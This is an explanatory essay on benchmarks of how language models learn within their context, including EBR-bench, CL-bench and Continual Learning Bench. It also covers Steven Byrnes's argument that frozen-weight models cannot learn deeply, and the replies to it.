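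The models did worst at empirical discovery and simulation, where they averaged 11.8%, about six points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer laws from data than to apply rules stated in the text. But in their results, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, which is above its overall score. The low average came from observational records, where it solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. This category also had the longest inputs, and every model did worse as inputs got longer. Most solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Difficulty with long texts may therefore explain part of the models' apparent weakness at induction.

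Dou and colleagues didn't test people, so it's hard to say how well a careful reader would do. The ten models date from 2025, and several of their developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Practicing a board game

CL-bench mostly measures learning from reading. The research group Epoch AI measured learning from practice in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, 21 of which count in the benchmark, EBR-bench. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies, and it needs little spatial reasoning. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses.

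Epoch gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map, told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, and encouraged them to take notes. The full record of so many games doesn't fit in a model's context, so when the context reaches a set length, the system replaces it with a summary. This step, called compaction, happens several times per playthrough. Afterward, the model retains what it learned only through its notes and these summaries.

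In July 2026, Epoch found almost no sign that models learned over 30 playthroughs of a game. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier only because their scores started higher.

Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue. Damage in this game moves cards off the top of the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Fewer rounds mean fewer chances to complete objectives:

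| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula $24/(1+f)$, where $f$ is the fatigue per round, as one would expect if the player also draws one card each round. The arithmetic is simple enough that the models should have learned to avoid fatigue after a few lost days, but they kept pursuing objectives and taking damage. They also experimented very little with their decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

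Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still fell well short of the expert. They had therefore failed to write equally useful notes for themselves, and they couldn't make full use of good notes when they had them. A more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

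### From no gain to five objectives

Comparing a model's early and late games is a poor way to measure learning, because a model told that its early games don't count may use them to experiment. Epoch AI therefore changed its method in late July. According to the benchmark's page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model now plays ten games, and its score is the better of the last two. In a separate run, it plays only two games and is told that both count. The learning score is the difference between the two runs, so a model that completes 12 objectives in the long run and 9 in the short one gets a 3. Taking the better of two games rewards luck, but equally in both runs.

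At first, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch attributes the improvement to better notes. The gain of five is substantial, but it is the best result from one setting.

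Epoch also recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out early. They used a text interface built on the same game engine and had up to ten playthroughs and 60 hours. The best of them completed all 21 objectives. Frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Epoch measured people's learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the first two games didn't count. The human and AI learning scores are therefore not directly comparable.

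One of the largest jumps in scores came from exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra used the card to get a perfect score in over half of its attempts. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark is supposed to test. The best human player had also used the card. Epoch has since banned it so that scores depend less on finding one trick. Finding the trick is arguably learning, but a model with access to the card database could also have found it by reading.

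### What the auditors objected to

Epoch hired an outside organization, Generality Labs, to audit the first version of the benchmark. The auditors praised the game as a test of play but concluded only that it "may measure continual learning", meaning learning that accumulates over long use. They thought the setup held the models back. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them, and compaction could interrupt the agents mid-game without warning.

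The auditors suggested turning off notes or compaction to see how much each contributed. Epoch AI considered this impractical because models compact several times in one game, and offered the comparison of ten playthroughs with two as an approximation. That comparison shows whether practice helps, but it can't separate the effect of notes from the effect of compaction.

Epoch declined to make models reorganize their notes regularly or to warn them before compaction, because it considers managing notes and handling compaction part of the ability being measured. It also kept each developer's own compaction method, because customers would use it. The auditors had also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch tried runs of 18 but dropped them in September because the extra games cost a lot and made little difference. A general learner should keep improving with experience, so this result is evidence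 against the models being general learners, unless their notes were what limited them.

Epoch acknowledges that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. Its results are best read as a measure of how well a model learns with ordinary tools.

### Learning over longer stretches of work

Other benchmarks replace the board game with professional tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used a similar control to Epoch's. A system works through a sequence of related problems, and its gain is its score minus the score of the same system with its memory wiped after every problem. (The benchmark's short name is also CL-Bench, but it is unrelated to the one by Dou and colleagues.)

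In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), each sequence of tasks has a hidden structure that only a system with memory can discover. In one sequence, a model plays 120 rounds of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In another, it answers questions about an unfamiliar database whose layout slowly changes, so it also has to notice when its knowledge is out of date.

Asawa and colleagues found that models often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Special memory software didn't fix this, and simply leaving the history in the context worked better. The leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* includes five systems built on GPT-5.4:

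| Setup | Overall score | Gain over no memory |
|---|---|---|
| History left in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| ACE, a system that maintains written lessons | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 0.057 | 0.120 |

The plain version had the best overall score, but the version with Mem0 gained more from experience. The overall score is measured from a fixed baseline, while the gain is measured from each system's own score without memory, so a system that starts low can gain more and still finish behind. The largest gain of any listed system was 0.241, about a quarter of the way from its score without memory to a reference ceiling. The newest Claude model listed is Opus 4.7, so these results predate the improvement on EBR-bench.

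*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, covers longer periods, with 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours and provide feedback along the way. Its experiments total about 38,000 hours. Average performance across tasks followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of working time, a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve. The curve was regular enough to predict later performance from early progress, and recent generations of models improved faster.

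A smooth curve suggests that the agents make steady use of feedback. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to try things, so the curve could rise partly because of search, even if the agent learns little that would help on the next problem. The memory-wiping control in Continual Learning Bench is better suited to distinguishing learning from search.

### The learner is the model plus its record

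In all of these tests, the system that learns consists of the transformer and the text it writes. Written reasoning gets around the depth limit of a single forward pass, and notes preserve results that would otherwise be lost when the context ends. This lets the system learn things that no single forward pass could, even though the weights never change.

How the record is handled can matter as much as learning. In August, Epoch compared two context lengths at which compaction starts. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the shorter context, equivalent to almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with it. These differences are as large as most of the learning gains Epoch reported in October. A low score can therefore mean that a model couldn't learn, that it learned something but didn't write it down, or that a useful note got lost among thousands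 of others.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, tested how much models' scores on CL-bench improve with better notes on the context. One copy of a model invented questions about a context, and another tried to answer them. When the second copy failed, other copies identified what it had missed and added the lesson to a file of "skills". The weights stayed frozen. Adding the finished file to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Everything in the file was already in the context, so the models had failed some tasks because they didn't extract what they needed from the text.

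As the questions became more extreme, the skills became too specialized and worked less well on ordinary questions, a problem that resembles overfitting. To deal with this, Si and colleagues tested earlier versions of the file on a small set of saved questions and kept the version with the best balance.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its CL-bench score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 gained little or got worse on several types of task. If a shortage of serial computation were the main obstacle, the improvement would probably be larger.

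### Byrnes's case against learning in the context

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that no amount of context can provide a certain kind of learning. His main examples are systems whose weights change as they learn, such as AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Such systems can start from nothing, build new knowledge on old, and discover strategies nobody showed them. Byrnes thinks discussions of continual learning focus too much on keeping track of information and too little on building new ways to understand the world.

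Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict every move of a deep Q-network, a system that learns Atari games by trial and error, as it goes from random play to competence. He then imagines freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play on its own. The original system would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but Byrnes expects the transformer would not, even with all those moves in its context. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover and run the learning algorithm. But training a transformer can only find the forward pass that best matches the training data, and he doesn't believe any practical forward pass can reproduce millions of weight updates that build on one another.

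In a second thought experiment, which concerns language models more directly, a developer removes all traces of linear algebra from the training data, then puts several textbooks on the subject in the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts depend on each other in long chains, and eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. A student learns the subject over weeks, and what she learns each week helps her understand the next week's material. Because the model's weights don't change, it has to make sense of the whole subject again in every forward pass.

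Nobody has run this experiment, and the benchmarks are only partial substitutes. Even a fictional legal system uses familiar ideas such as contracts and precedents, and Earthborne Rangers uses decks and damage. Recombining known ideas isn't the kind of learning Byrnes means. Dou and colleagues make a similar distinction, since in CL-bench the knowledge is new but the model relies on reasoning skills it already has. One of their results fits his view. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying unfamiliar legal and regulatory rules, while most solved fewer than 15% of those about new mathematical formalisms, where the concepts are more likely to be unfamiliar. Differences in difficulty could also explain the gap.

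### Replies to Byrnes

The main reply is that a model can write down an idea it has formed in its upper layers, and its lower layers can pick up the idea from the text in the next pass. The stored keys and values for that text then partly substitute for updated weights. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material. The books already explain what a matrix is, and if one forward pass isn't enough to understand them, it won't be enough to understand the notes either.

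Chen and colleagues prove that written steps get around the depth limit. Byrnes accepts that a language model could in principle emulate any computation this way without understanding it, but considers this irrelevant in practice. The disagreement is therefore about whether any explanation would let a realistic model grasp enough of a new concept, in one pass, to take the next useful step. A model might find such explanations by writing many attempts and learning which ones helped it. The skill files of Si and colleagues are a small step in this direction, since rewriting the same knowledge helped the model use it.

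Another reply concerns post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task instead of imitation. As the tasks get longer, a model that learns partway through has an advantage, so training should favor circuits that make such learning possible. Byrnes extends his claim to this case, maintaining that no training method can teach a frozen transformer to imitate large-scale weight updates. The rise in learning scores on EBR-bench is what one would expect if the reply were right, but it doesn't show which change in the models was responsible, and the amount learned is tiny compared with what Byrnes has in mind. One respondent also suggested that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many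 easy improvements left to find.

Respondents also pointed to in-context reinforcement learning, including Algorithm Distillation, in which transformers imitate the learning histories of other agents. Byrnes thinks this field confuses learning a strategy from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then beats it in five minutes, has learned the boss's weak point but may have learned nothing about how to find one. He proposes ending the training records well before the teacher masters the task and testing whether the student goes on to outperform the best results in those records.

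This is a fair criticism of Laskin and colleagues, whose records continued until the task was solved. Their transformer found goals in positions absent from its training, but it may have learned a search routine that suits only that kind of environment. The transformer that matched SARSA on a small grid is a better counterexample, since it applied an update rule a hundred times with frozen weights. One respondent reported another, an LSTM that imitated a standard method for choosing among uncertain payoffs over 50 steps and then kept learning until step 100. Both show that a frozen network can run a learning rule for longer than a single pass allows. But the problems were very small, and Byrnes's claim is about learning that changes millions of parameters over millions of steps.

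### Whether a frozen model learns at all

An earlier dispute was over whether models learn anything during use, when their weights are frozen. In a 2024 interview, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test how well AI handles novelty, said that a language model in use is only doing static inference and, because its weights are frozen, isn't learning or adapting to the task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been using GPT-4o on those puzzles, thought that models at the time did at least some useful learning from their context.

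Greenblatt was right on the literal question. The weights stay fixed during use, but the activations change, and models use them to learn invented labels and fit functions they have never seen. De Wynter's definition of learning doesn't require the weights to change.

In the same interview, Chollet made a more defensible point about a spectrum of methods that solve problems by recombining what they already have. At one end, program search combines a few basic operations in long chains. At the other, a language model combines an enormous number of memorized patterns, but only shallowly. A participant in the discussion suggested interpreting Chollet as saying that models do learn in context, but their search there is too shallow to take them far from what they memorized. On this reading, a model's success at common tasks makes it look more adaptable than it is.

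ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test, makes this easier to measure. It puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where memorized knowledge is less useful, and counts how many actions the model needs. In the levels that GPT-6 Astra completed, it generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model with frozen weights doesn't adapt to its task.

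The tools around the model again made a difference. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports a nearly perfect result with a custom adaptation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%. In one advanced setup, Astra could also write and run its own code. Writing, testing and revising a program during a task is a form of the program search that Chollet placed at the other end of his spectrum, and a model can do it without changing its weights.
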